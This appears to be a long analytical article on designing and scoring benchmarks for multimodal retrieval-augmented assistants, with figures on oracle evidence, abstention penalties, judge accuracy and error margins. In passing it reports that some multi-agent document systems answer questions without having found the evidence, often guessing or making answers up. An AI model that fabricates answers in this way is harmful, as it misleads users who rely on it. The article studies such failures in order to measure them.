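*MRAG-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave an oracle test to both people and models. Its 1,353 multiple-choice questions are about photos that are hard to identify, such as a car seen from an odd angle, a kitten of a rare breed or a building still under construction. The correct pictures show the same thing in a more familiar form. Three people and 14 models answered the questions without help, then with five pictures that CLIP had retrieved, and then with up to five correct ones. Random guessing would score 24.8%.

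| | No pictures (%) | Retrieved pictures (%) | Correct pictures (%) | Share of errors removed by correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.5 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 69.0 | 74.5 | 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 61.7 | 65.9 | 71.4 | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9 | 63.6 | 71.1 | 28% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 53.3 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 12% |

People gained 33.2 points from the correct pictures, while GPT-4o gained 5.8. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that models use retrieved pictures poorly. GPT-4o started far ahead and had less to gain, so the last column divides each gain by the errors made without the pictures. People still did much better on that measure, although GPT-4o ended with the higher score.

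Part of the gap may come from giving the models pictures without captions. A clear photo of the right car helped only if the model could name the car from it, whereas a real search usually returns a picture with a name attached.

For questions about keyboards with missing keys, the correct picture shows a complete keyboard, which should be easy to compare with the one in the question. With that picture, people's scores rose from 58.8% to 83.3%, while GPT-4o's fell from 47.6% to 31.0%. Most other models' scores also fell or barely changed. The picture supplies all the outside knowledge needed, so the models are failing to compare the two images.

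Hu and colleagues tested one open model with four retrievers and found that its accuracy closely tracked recall at 5 (a correlation of 95%, though from only four data points). The model's accuracy still differed by 2.1 points between two retrievers with similar recall. The researchers suspect that the order of the pictures caused this difference.

Newer open models have improved, but unevenly. *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* repeated the test in 2026 with five models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Five correct pictures added 10.6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 59.4% to 70.0%, but only 2.6 for Gemma 3 12B. The same study had a small model judge whether each candidate picture would help, then gave the five best to the model answering the question. Gemma scored 63.9% with these and 59.4% with the pictures people had chosen. A model can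 therefore beat its oracle score, which measures how well it uses the evidence annotators thought it needed.

### Newer models, one kind of help at a time

*Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a much larger test, VC-VQA, which has 30,000 questions, each with a photo, and a collection drawn from Wikipedia. The researchers tested 21 models, first with only the photo and question, then also with the names of the relevant things in the photo, and then with the exact sentence or picture that held the answer. Two further conditions used real searches of the collection, one with a single search and the other with an agent that could crop the photo and search several times.

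| Model | Photo and question (%) | With names (%) | With gold evidence (%) | Single search (%) | Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.3 | 68.8 | 88.4 | 45.3 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.5 | 72.2 | 88.4 | 47.4 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 57.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 54.2 | 77.8 | 88.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |

Without help, GPT-5.4 answered 62.5% of the questions wrongly. Giving it the names of the things pictured cut that error rate by 34.7 points, and adding the gold evidence cut it by another 16.2, leaving 11.6%. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are 22.6 points, 10.2 points and 10.1%. Recognition was the largest source of error for both models, by a wider margin than in Oh and colleagues' tests on smart-glasses photos.

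The average combines kinds of question with very different results. When the answer was a written fact about something in the photo, names raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.8% to 77.0%. When the answer was visible only in another picture of the same thing, names raised it from 56.6% to 57.7%, while the gold picture raised it to 85.6%. Models have apparently memorised many facts about named things, but much less about how those things look on a given occasion.

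Some of the loss attributed to recognition may come from refusals to name people. Part of VC-VQA comes from a collection of celebrity photos, and companies often train their assistants not to identify people by their faces. On the questions that depend on first recognising something in the photo, GPT-4o scored 10.4%, while Qwen2.5-VL, a much smaller open model, scored 39.9%. GPT-4o's vision is unlikely to be that much worse, so a benchmark should count refusals to name a person separately from wrong names.

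Real searches produced only a small part of the gains seen in the oracle tests. Gemini gained 32.8 points when given perfect evidence but 4.8 when the agent searched for evidence. The agent always used Qwen3.6-27B for planning, whichever model wrote the answer, and CLIP for image search, so a stronger agent would probably do better. Ma and colleagues also let Qwen3.6-27B search the live web, which raised its score from 46.5% to 54.8%. Without reverse image search, which looks up a photo to find out what it shows, the model scored only 48.7%.

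*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests some of the strongest models of late 2026 on document pages. People wrote its 15,000 typed questions about charts, tables and mixed layouts in real PDFs, and marked the supporting pages. The results below come from 1,452 test questions. Partly right answers count half.

| Model | Question only (%) | Three retrieved pages (%) | All pages (%) | Gold pages (%) |
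|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 74.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 7 points lower with retrieved pages than with gold pages. They lost little when the search had found all the gold pages, and much more when it had missed some. The older Gemini models lost a lot even when they had every gold page, often citing the right page but copying the wrong number from it. A team using one of those models would gain little from a better search until it had fixed these reading errors.

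Sourati and colleagues also measured reading separately, using tables that annotators had typed out. Adding these transcriptions to the gold pages raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions by 13.2 points. For tables in financial reports, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. The pages already contained the numbers, but the model had failed to read them.

Agents closed most of the gap between retrieved and gold pages for GPT-5.4. It scored 74.4% with three retrieved pages, 77.9% with the best agent system and 78.8% with the gold pages. The gains were mostly on tables. Collections that mix kinds of material are harder to search. *MultiHaystack* (2026), which covers images, videos and documents, found that searching only the right kind of material gave results close to those with the gold evidence. A benchmark with a mixed collection should therefore report recall for each kind of material as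 well as overall.

### How often would a chain of searches have the evidence?

An assistant that relies on search to answer a question about a photo needs both the right object and the right fact. On CRAG-MM, Wang and colleagues put recall at 58.0% for image search with hand-cropped photos and 88.6% for web search. Multiplying the two gives

0.580 × 0.886 = 0.514

so the assistant would have the evidence for about 51% of questions.

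The multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently, meaning that the web search does as well on questions whose object the image search found as on the others. This is unlikely to be exactly true, since an obscure product may be missing from both the pictures and the web pages. But the resulting error can't be very large, because the share would be 58.0% if the failures overlapped as much as possible and 58.0 − 11.4 = 46.6% if they never overlapped.

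The 88.6% is a more serious worry, because it benefits from the annotators' ready-made queries and few assistants read 50 results.

However, a model may recognise the object without any search. GPT-5 named about 60% of the objects in Oh and colleagues' version of the benchmark. If the model's failures were independent of the image search's, at least one of the two would have the right name for 1 − 0.42 × 0.40 = 83% of the photos, and the assistant could have the evidence for about 74% of the questions. This estimate is optimistic because the assistant must also choose the right name when the two disagree, but it explains why a strong model can beat the 51%. The model may also know the fact itself, and about 7% of CRAG-MM's single questions need only the photo.

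### Assigning each error to a step

Averages like these show where a system is weak overall. To decide what to fix, developers need a label for each wrong answer. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks for agents, counts only the first error in the log of the agent's steps and treats later ones as its consequences. For questions about pictures, this rule leads to four checks, in this order.

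1. Recognition. Did the system's search queries, or its answer, refer to the right object? If the dryer in the photo is the Korean model and the query names its European twin, the error is one of recognition.
2. Search. Did the results contain every gold item, in a form the model could read? If the query was right but the rating page never came back, the search failed.
3. Reading. If all the evidence was there, run the question again with the needed facts typed out. If the answer is now right, the model had misread something, such as a 60 on the rating plate as a 50.
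4. Reasoning. If the answer is still wrong, a person should check the question and the reference answer. If both are sound, the model failed to draw the conclusion, for instance by comparing the voltages and ignoring the frequencies.

A model's answers vary between runs, so the benchmark's makers should first rerun each failed question several times unchanged. Otherwise a lucky second attempt will look like proof that typing out the facts helped.

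When each error is assigned to the first step that failed, raw error counts make later steps look better than they are, because fewer questions reach them intact. Suppose an assistant gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the 40 errors consist of 18 in recognition, 9 in search, 8 in reading and 5 in reasoning. Search seems to fail half as often as recognition. But only 82 questions reached search with the right object, so search failed on 9 of 82, or 11%. Reading failed on 8 of 73, also 11%, and reasoning on 5 of 65, or 8%. Systems should be compared on these rates, which can also be used to estimate the gain from fixing a step. If recognition became perfect, and the 18 rescued questions were no harder than the rest, about 13 of them would be answered correctly.

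Commercial assistants often don't show their queries or the pages they read. Developers can then only supply the object's name, then the gold evidence, then the typed-out facts, and note which addition makes the answer right. When two steps fail on the same question, this method gives a different label from the one developers would assign using a log. If an assistant misidentifies the dryer and would also have missed the rating page, supplying the name won't correct the answer but supplying the evidence will, so developers record a search failure. With the log, they would have recorded a recognition failure. Results from the two methods shouldn't go in the same table.

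The checks are worth running on some of the right answers too. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) lists six kinds of failure that a final score can hide, including a right answer based on the wrong evidence. For example, an assistant might identify the wrong dryer and still correctly answer no by luck, because that dryer doesn't work in Europe either.

Labelling errors is also slow, and the labels are sometimes uncertain. *Fine-MFA* (2026) found that it is hard to identify the source of a multimodal agent's failure, and hardest to reconstruct how the first mistake led to the later ones. Two people should label the same sample of errors independently. If they often disagree about whether a mistake was in reading or reasoning, the benchmark's makers should merge those two categories.

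## Grading answers and reporting scores

Labelling each error by hand is too slow for routine use, so a benchmark also needs a rule that turns thousands of answers into a few numbers. The rule should treat a wrong answer differently from an abstention (an "I don't know" reply), because a wrong yes about the Seoul dryer does its buyer more harm than no answer.

### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

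On CRAG-MM, Wang and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, then average over the questions. A system that has a probability p of being right can expect to earn

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

points by answering and 0 by abstaining. It therefore gains by answering only when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer costs L points instead of one, answering pays when

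p − L(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > L / (1 + L)

If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, a 3-point penalty for wrong answers means that answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A 9-point penalty raises that threshold to 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so a benchmark that counts only right answers always rewards guessing over abstaining.

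The table shows scores under four penalties for GPT-5 with its own web search (62.7% right and 30.5% wrong on CRAG-MM) and for the plain GPT-5 Mini pipeline (48.7% right and 17.2% wrong).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | How sure a system should be | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 62.7 | 48.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 32.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.7 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 75% | −28.8 | −2.9 |

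At CRAG-MM's own penalty, the two systems score about the same but behave very differently. If they did equally well on the questions that both answered, GPT-5 got only about half of its extra answers right. Dividing GPT-5's surplus of right answers by its surplus of wrong ones gives 14.0 / 13.3, or about 1.05, and the smaller model scores higher at any penalty above that. At a penalty of 3, a system that says "I don't know" to everything scores 0 and beats both.

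A benchmark should publish the shares of both right and wrong answers. Readers can then choose a penalty for wrong answers that fits their use, which might be small for film trivia and large for questions about mains electricity.

The prompt should also state the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues told the systems to reply "I don't know" when unsure, but didn't tell them the penalty. GPT-5's behaviour would have been sensible under a lower one. Running the test at two different stated penalties would show whether a system can adjust its caution.

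### Answering without the evidence

Some scoring schemes leave out abstention, which can make a careful system look like the worst one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assess Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Shen, Wang and colleagues) presents Double-Bench, a set of 5,168 typed questions over 72,880 document pages in six languages. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 10. Scores of 7 or more counted as right, 3 or less as wrong, and the rest as partly right. The figures below are percentages.

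| System | Evidence in the first five pages | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDocAgent | 68.8 | 64.5 | 12.6 | 22.9 |
| ColQwen2.5 search with GPT-4o | 79.5 | 60.4 | 13.5 | 26.1 |
| ViDoRAG | 68.2 | 53.6 | 13.8 | 32.6 |
| M3DocRAG | 60.8 | 45.1 | 12.1 | 42.8 |

When its search fails, M3DocRAG usually detects the failure and declines to answer. MDocAgent and ViDoRAG, which use several cooperating agents, answer nearly every question whether or not they have found the evidence. According to *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, these answers are often guesses or entirely made up.

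The three answer columns add up to 100% and none of them is for abstentions, so M3DocRAG's refusals are almost certainly counted among its "wrong" answers. We can't rescore the table without knowing how many there were, but we can work out how many would change the ranking. We assume that MDocAgent never abstained and that partly right answers earn nothing. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, M3DocRAG would overtake MDocAgent only if refusals made up at least 39.3 of its 42.8 percentage points of "wrong" answers, which is unlikely. With a penalty of 3, 26.4 points would be enough.

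Double-Bench also shows that partial credit can inflate the scores of models that haven't read the source. On questions that need only one page, GPT-4o without search got 10.9% right and 74.8% partly right. With the gold pages, it got 67.8% right and 14.1% partly right. If a partly right answer earned half a point, the scores would be about 48 and 75, so GPT-4o would earn nearly two thirds as many points without the pages as with them. Vague, plausible answers are easy to produce from memory. Benchmarks should report partly right answers in a separate column and exclude them from the main score.

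### Longer answers and their sources

A single verdict works for an answer like "Frank Gehry" but not for three paragraphs with ten correct facts and two invented ones. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) splits an answer into small claims that a grader can check one at a time. Its framework, MiRAGE, produces two scores.

InfoF1 measures the information in the answer. Its precision is the share of the answer's claims that the evidence supports, and its recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the answer. CiteF1 measures the citations. Its precision is the share of the answer's claims that their own cited sources support. Its recall is the share of the reference claims that the answer states in a sentence citing a source that really supports them. Each score combines its precision P and recall R in the usual way:

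F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose an assistant makes four claims about the dryer:

- It runs on 220 volts at 60 hertz, citing a page that gives only the price.
- The European supply is 230 volts at 50 hertz, citing a page about that supply.
- The dryer won't work properly in Europe, citing the maker's page on use abroad.
- The maker sells a converter for it, citing the same page, which doesn't mention one.

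The reference answer has five claims. The assistant made four claims, three of which match the first three in the reference. Information precision is therefore 3/4 and recall is 3/5, so InfoF1 is 0.67. Only two of the assistant's claims have a source that supports them, so citation precision is 2/4, citation recall is 2/5, and CiteF1 is 0.44. The two F1 scores differ only because of the electrical rating, which is correct but which the user could not confirm from the cited source.

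A grader can check claims against the original sources or against a substitute, such as a human-written article. The second method takes much less work, but the grader will penalise true claims that the substitute leaves out.

Martin and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, to check whether the scores match human judgement. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, multiplied here by 100. Identical rankings score 100 and unrelated ones about 0. The results below are for WikiVideo, where systems write an article from several videos. Annotators rated each article's overall quality and separately judged whether the videos supported each claim.

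| Metric | Agreement with overall ratings | Agreement on support in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| InfoF1 precision, checked against the videos | 20.8 | 73.3 |
| InfoF1 precision, checked against reference text | 39.1 | −6.7 |
| InfoF1 recall, checked against reference text | 66.6 | −13.3 |
| RAGAs faithfulness | 18.2 | 3.0 |
| ALCE claim recall | 11.6 | −5.2 |
| ARGUE coverage | −0.1 | −13.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 56.1 | −11.5 |
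| BERTScore | 69.2 | 0.0 |

RAGAs, ALCE and ARGUE are metrics for text-only RAG, and Martin and colleagues adapted them to video. ROUGE-L compares the wording of an answer with that of a reference text, while BERTScore compares their meaning.

InfoF1 precision was the only metric in the table that tracked whether the videos supported the claims, and only when it checked the claims against all the videos relevant to the topic. RAGAs faithfulness also checks claims against videos, but it uses the ones that the system received as context, and it scored only 3.0. ROUGE-L and BERTScore don't use the sources, so they can't detect an unsupported claim that resembles the reference. ALCE and ARGUE score citations sentence by sentence, so one unsupported detail can make a sentence fail even if it also contains three supported claims. ALCE also joins all the cited sources into one input, which current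 models can't handle with several long videos. MiRAGE's citation precision had a modest agreement of 26.7 with the annotators' support judgements, while agreement for the ALCE and ARGUE citation scores was slightly negative.

In Martin and colleagues' own figures, BERTScore agreed slightly better than MiRAGE with people's overall ratings, although they conclude that MiRAGE agrees best on every type of judgement. On WikiVideo-25, a later set of the same kind, no metric's agreement with the ratings exceeded 16.1. The first test also covered only ten topics and three versions of one system, so the individual figures are rough. The evidence is stronger for text reports, where MiRAGE scored 77.7 on coverage and 79.2 on citations, against 54.9 and 66.3 for ARGUE.

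Annotators' overall ratings hardly reflected whether the videos supported an answer's claims. Their claim-by-claim checks against the videos had an average agreement of only 11.9 with those ratings. A benchmark that asked people which answer they preferred would therefore miss many invented claims.

For MiRAGE, Martin and colleagues tested how well models check claims against text, audio and video, but not against still images. The best model was right 73.3% of the time on text, 79.6% on video and 70.1% on video with sound, while a smaller model was right only 22.1% of the time on video. Anyone using the method on photos or scanned charts would first have to measure how accurately the model checks claims against them. MiRAGE also doesn't score refusals such as "the videos do not show where the fire started", so answers that partly abstain need to be counted separately.

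### Grading whole tasks against a rubric

When an assistant's output is a slide deck or a marked-up drawing, graders usually work from a rubric, a list of specific things the output must contain. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent example for visual material, Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark. Professionals with at least five years' experience wrote its 200 tasks, which come from ten sectors. Each task comes with 7.3 files on average, such as floor plans, circuit diagrams or radiographs. The agent has to find the relevant details in these files and can also search the web, but the benchmark isn't a pure test of RAG because the files are supplied with the task.

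Each rubric has about 71 criteria with weights w from 1 to 5. If s is 1 when the output meets a criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the task's score is

score = Σ w·s / Σ w

Singh and colleagues then separated easy criteria from hard ones by running four slightly older models three times each. They counted a criterion as easy if all four models passed it in at least two of the three runs, which left 7,888 hard criteria out of 14,284. The current models all scored above 95% on the easy criteria, so the differences between them come from the hard ones.

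| Model | Hard criteria (%) | All criteria (%) | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6 | 73.3 | $35.28 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3 | 71.9 | $5.63 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0 | 71.0 | $10.29 | 33.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2 | 69.3 | $6.03 | 18.5 |

Taking away a model's tool for viewing images can show whether a benchmark's tasks need pictures. Without the tool, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 5.9 points lower on the hard criteria, while its score on GDPval, an earlier set of workplace tasks, didn't change. The drop is modest because the model found ways around the missing tool, including redrawing pictures as patterns of text characters. That worked to some extent on clean technical drawings but failed on photographs and medical scans. The same check would suit any benchmark with a rubric, because an agent may be able to meet many of the criteria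 from text alone.

Rubrics can also dilute factual accuracy by combining it with other qualities in one score. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*, reports from the company's announcement that Google's rubrics give about 75% of the weight to factual accuracy and 25% to visual design. A user of a RAG assistant would want those as two scores. The rubrics also record which criteria depend on others, for example when a conclusion rests on a measurement read from a drawing, but the score ignores these links. For questions about a photo, recognising the object should be a condition for most of the other points. Otherwise a neat report on the wrong dryer could earn points for layout, citations and the European voltage.

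### Checking the model judge

Nearly all these scores come from a model judge, a language model that grades answers against a reference. Before trusting a judge, a benchmark's makers need human grades for a sample of answers from several systems. At least two people should grade each answer, because the agreement between them sets the best result a judge could achieve. They should not know which system wrote the answer.

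Singh and colleagues did this for 50 tasks, with three experts per task. Their judge, GPT-6 Luna, opened the finished files, viewed the pages as images and ran code to inspect spreadsheet formulas. It agreed with the experts on 96.2% of the criteria, while the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

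Chance agreement was 57.6%, so κ = (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge was somewhat lenient, passing 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed and failing 2.1% of those they had passed. With an error rate of 3.8% per criterion, and assuming independent errors, it would grade only about 6% of 71-criterion tasks without a mistake. Singh and colleagues therefore don't report how many tasks met every criterion.

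A judge model can have high overall accuracy and still make many mistakes on the answers that are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o, their judge for CRAG-MM, was 99.1% accurate. It caught 91.7% of the answers that really were wrong, but when it marked an answer wrong, people agreed only 68.1% of the time. These two rates imply about 0.51 mistakes for every truly wrong answer. Such mistakes made up 1.3% of the sample, so truly wrong answers made up about 1.3 / 0.51, or 2.5%, of it. The same calculation for right answers gives about 11%. The other 87% or so must be "I don't know" replies, which are easy to recognise. On the remaining answers, the judge was wrong roughly 9% of the time.

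An error rate of that size would matter more than most differences between systems. The judge recognised 90.8% of right answers and passed 8.3% of wrong ones. If those rates held for a whole test, the true share of right answers would be

(measured share of right answers − 0.083 × share of questions answered) / (0.908 − 0.083)

For GPT-5, this gives 66.6% right and 26.6% wrong, a score of 40.0 instead of 32.2. The GPT-5 Mini pipeline's score would rise from 31.5 to 38.9. The correction is approximate because it is based on very few wrong answers. More questions would not remove this kind of error.

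Benchmark makers should measure the judge's agreement with human graders separately for each type of question. If a judge is right on 98% of 900 simple facts and 70% of 100 comparisons, its overall accuracy is 95.2%, which hides how unreliable its grades for comparisons are. Estimating a 10% error rate to within 6 points takes about 100 human-graded answers per type, or 600 for six types. The sample should leave out abstentions, and the makers should compare the judge's errors across systems. Singh and colleagues chose an OpenAI model as judge partly to avoid favouring Google's own models, and they see no sign that it favoured OpenAI's, because GPT-6 Astra came last. That is weak evidence, since Astra might have done even worse under a neutral judge. Checking the judge's passes against human grades for each model would show whether it passes a larger share of OpenAI's wrong answers than of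 other models'.

Whether the judge needs the image depends on the reference answer. The CRAG-MM judge receives only the question, the reference and the assistant's answer. This is enough when the reference is a name or a number, but not when the question is about one of three cars and the assistant describes a different car in terms that also fit the reference. The MKA judge doesn't receive the input files either, but every criterion states the expected value. The experts, who had the files, agreed with the judge on 96.2% of criteria, so well-written criteria seem to make up for most of what the judge can't check.

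A judge that is given the photo may solve the question again, misread the 60 on the rating plate as a 50, and overrule a correct reference. The makers can grade the same human-labelled sample with and without the photo and, for each type, keep whichever version agrees better with people. When answers cite pictures as evidence, the judge must look at them. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which contains 140 tasks that call for long cited reports, describes judging the faithful use of visual evidence as an open challenge.

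### Scoring conversations

CRAG-MM scores its conversations with the same three point values and stops a conversation after two failures in a row. An abstention counts as a failure, and the remaining questions score 0. Wang and colleagues average the points within each conversation and then across conversations, so a two-question conversation counts as much as a six-question one.

Suppose an assistant gets the first of five questions right, gets the second wrong, and abstains on the third. The early-stopping rule then ends the conversation and scores the last two questions as 0, so the total is 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. If the assistant would have answered those two correctly, it would have averaged 0.4 without the rule. The rule also raises the scores of bad systems. One that gets everything wrong averages −0.4 instead of −1, because the conversation stops after two wrong answers.

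Abstaining now has a cost that it didn't have for single questions. After one failure, another abstention is certain to end the conversation, while a guess might save it. Let V be the number of points the system can expect from the rest of the conversation. Answering is then worth p(1 + V) − (1 − p), which is positive when

p > 1 / (2 + V)

With three questions left, each worth 0.4 points on average, V is 1.2 and the threshold falls from 50% to 31%. A system tuned for this rule should therefore guess most readily right after a failure. The results are consistent with this. Gemini 2.5 Flash without search was wrong on only 13.4% of questions, but 88.1% of its conversations were stopped. Claude Sonnet 4 with web search was wrong on 34.6% and had the fewest conversations stopped, at 25.0%.

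Ending a conversation early makes some sense because real users give up on an unhelpful assistant, but a long run of "I don't know" replies does less harm than two false answers. A better rule would stop only after two wrong answers, and the benchmark's makers should also publish the score without early stopping. They could also run each conversation a second time with the assistant's earlier replies replaced by correct ones. If later answers improve, the assistant's own mistakes had misled it. Without the second run, this failure would look like an inability to follow the conversation.

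### How much of a difference is chance

Two systems can differ by several points because of which questions happened to be in the test. With a share r of right answers and w of wrong ones, the variance of a single question's score is

variance = r + w − (r − w)²

and the 95% margin of error for n independent questions is 1.96 × √(variance / n). For GPT-5, the variance is 0.627 + 0.305 − 0.322² = 0.828. The margin is ±5.6 points for 1,000 questions and ±8.9 for 400. The GPT-5 Mini pipeline has a smaller variance, 0.560, because it abstains more often, and its margins are ±4.6 and ±7.3. A gap of 0.7 points between the two is far too small to mean anything.

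Margins of error are wider for the +1/0/−1 score than for plain accuracy, because changing an answer from wrong to right raises that question's score by 2 instead of 1. Measuring accuracy to within 5 points takes about 385 questions, while measuring the +1/0/−1 score that precisely takes about 1,270 for a system like GPT-5. Wang and colleagues say that most slices of CRAG-MM are large enough for a margin below 5 points, but their public test set has at most 30% of the questions. It has at most about 139 of the 462 questions that require only reading the image, which gives a margin of about ±15 points.

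Comparing systems question by question is more precise, because a hard question tends to be hard for all of them. On the hard criteria in MKA, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.3 ± 3.2 and GPT-6 Astra 50.2 ± 3.3. Carbon's lead is probably real even though these ranges overlap, because the average difference per task was 4.1 points, with a 95% range of 1.0 to 7.1. Claude Fable 5.2 led Carbon by 2.2 points, but the range was −0.9 to 5.5, so that lead could easily be chance. Singh and colleagues found the ranges for these differences by bootstrapping, which means drawing 200 tasks at random from the 200, allowing repeats, recalculating the difference, and doing this many times.

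For conversations, the draw should pick whole conversations, because answers within one tend to succeed or fail together when they share a photo and a history. For example, 400 conversations averaging 4.9 questions give 1,960 answers, but if scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, those answers carry only as much information as about 900 independent ones. The same problem arises when a benchmark asks several separate questions about one photo.

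Models' scores also vary from one run to the next. Singh and colleagues ran each model once per task, and acknowledge that their ranges leave out this variation. If 0.2 of GPT-5's variance of 0.83 came from differences between runs, averaging three runs would reduce the margin for 1,000 questions only from ±5.6 to ±5.2, at three times the cost. More questions are a better use of money, but a few repeated runs are still needed to measure the variation.

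### What to publish with the score

A score is hard to interpret without baselines. The simplest baseline is a system that always abstains, which scores 0. Several models scored below that in the CRAG-MM tests. The closed-book score and the oracle test show how much search could add, and a plain pipeline shows how much a more elaborate design improves the score. On Double-Bench, a single call to GPT-4o after a ColQwen2.5 search answered 60.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 64.5% for MDocAgent. MDocAgent takes much longer because it runs its agents one after another, so whether the four extra points are worth it depends on how long the user is willing to wait.

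Search settings can change a result as much as the model does, so a report should include them with the score. Wang and colleagues report that their pipeline kept images with a similarity above 0.75 and gave the model up to 2,000 tokens of image results and 8,000 of web text. For the commercial assistants, they give the exact model versions and the dates of the queries. Even partners' reports can differ slightly. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), which presents the public leaderboard for the same tasks, lists a tool for fetching web pages that Singh and colleagues don't mention. It puts the average cost per task at $31.97 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $6.29 for Gemini 4 Carbon, while Singh and colleagues give $35.28 and $5.63. The scores match, but Claude costs about five times as much as Gemini in Artificial Analysis' figures and about six times as much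 in Singh and colleagues'.

Benchmark makers should report cost in money, with the date of the price list, because a system that uses fewer tokens can still cost more. GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens per task as Gemini 4 Carbon and cost slightly more. Benchmark makers should also separate the cost of building the index, including any captioning, from the cost of each question. Suppose one system costs $200 to index a collection and half a cent per question, while another costs $20 and two cents per question. The second is cheaper up to 12,000 questions, and the first is cheaper after that. For delay, the median and the slowest tenth of answers are more useful than the average, which a few very long searches can distort.

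The benchmark's makers should also release every answer with the items the system retrieved and the judge's verdict. Other researchers can then apply a different penalty, regrade the answers with a better judge, or check whether the retrieved items supported a system's right answers, without paying to run the systems again.
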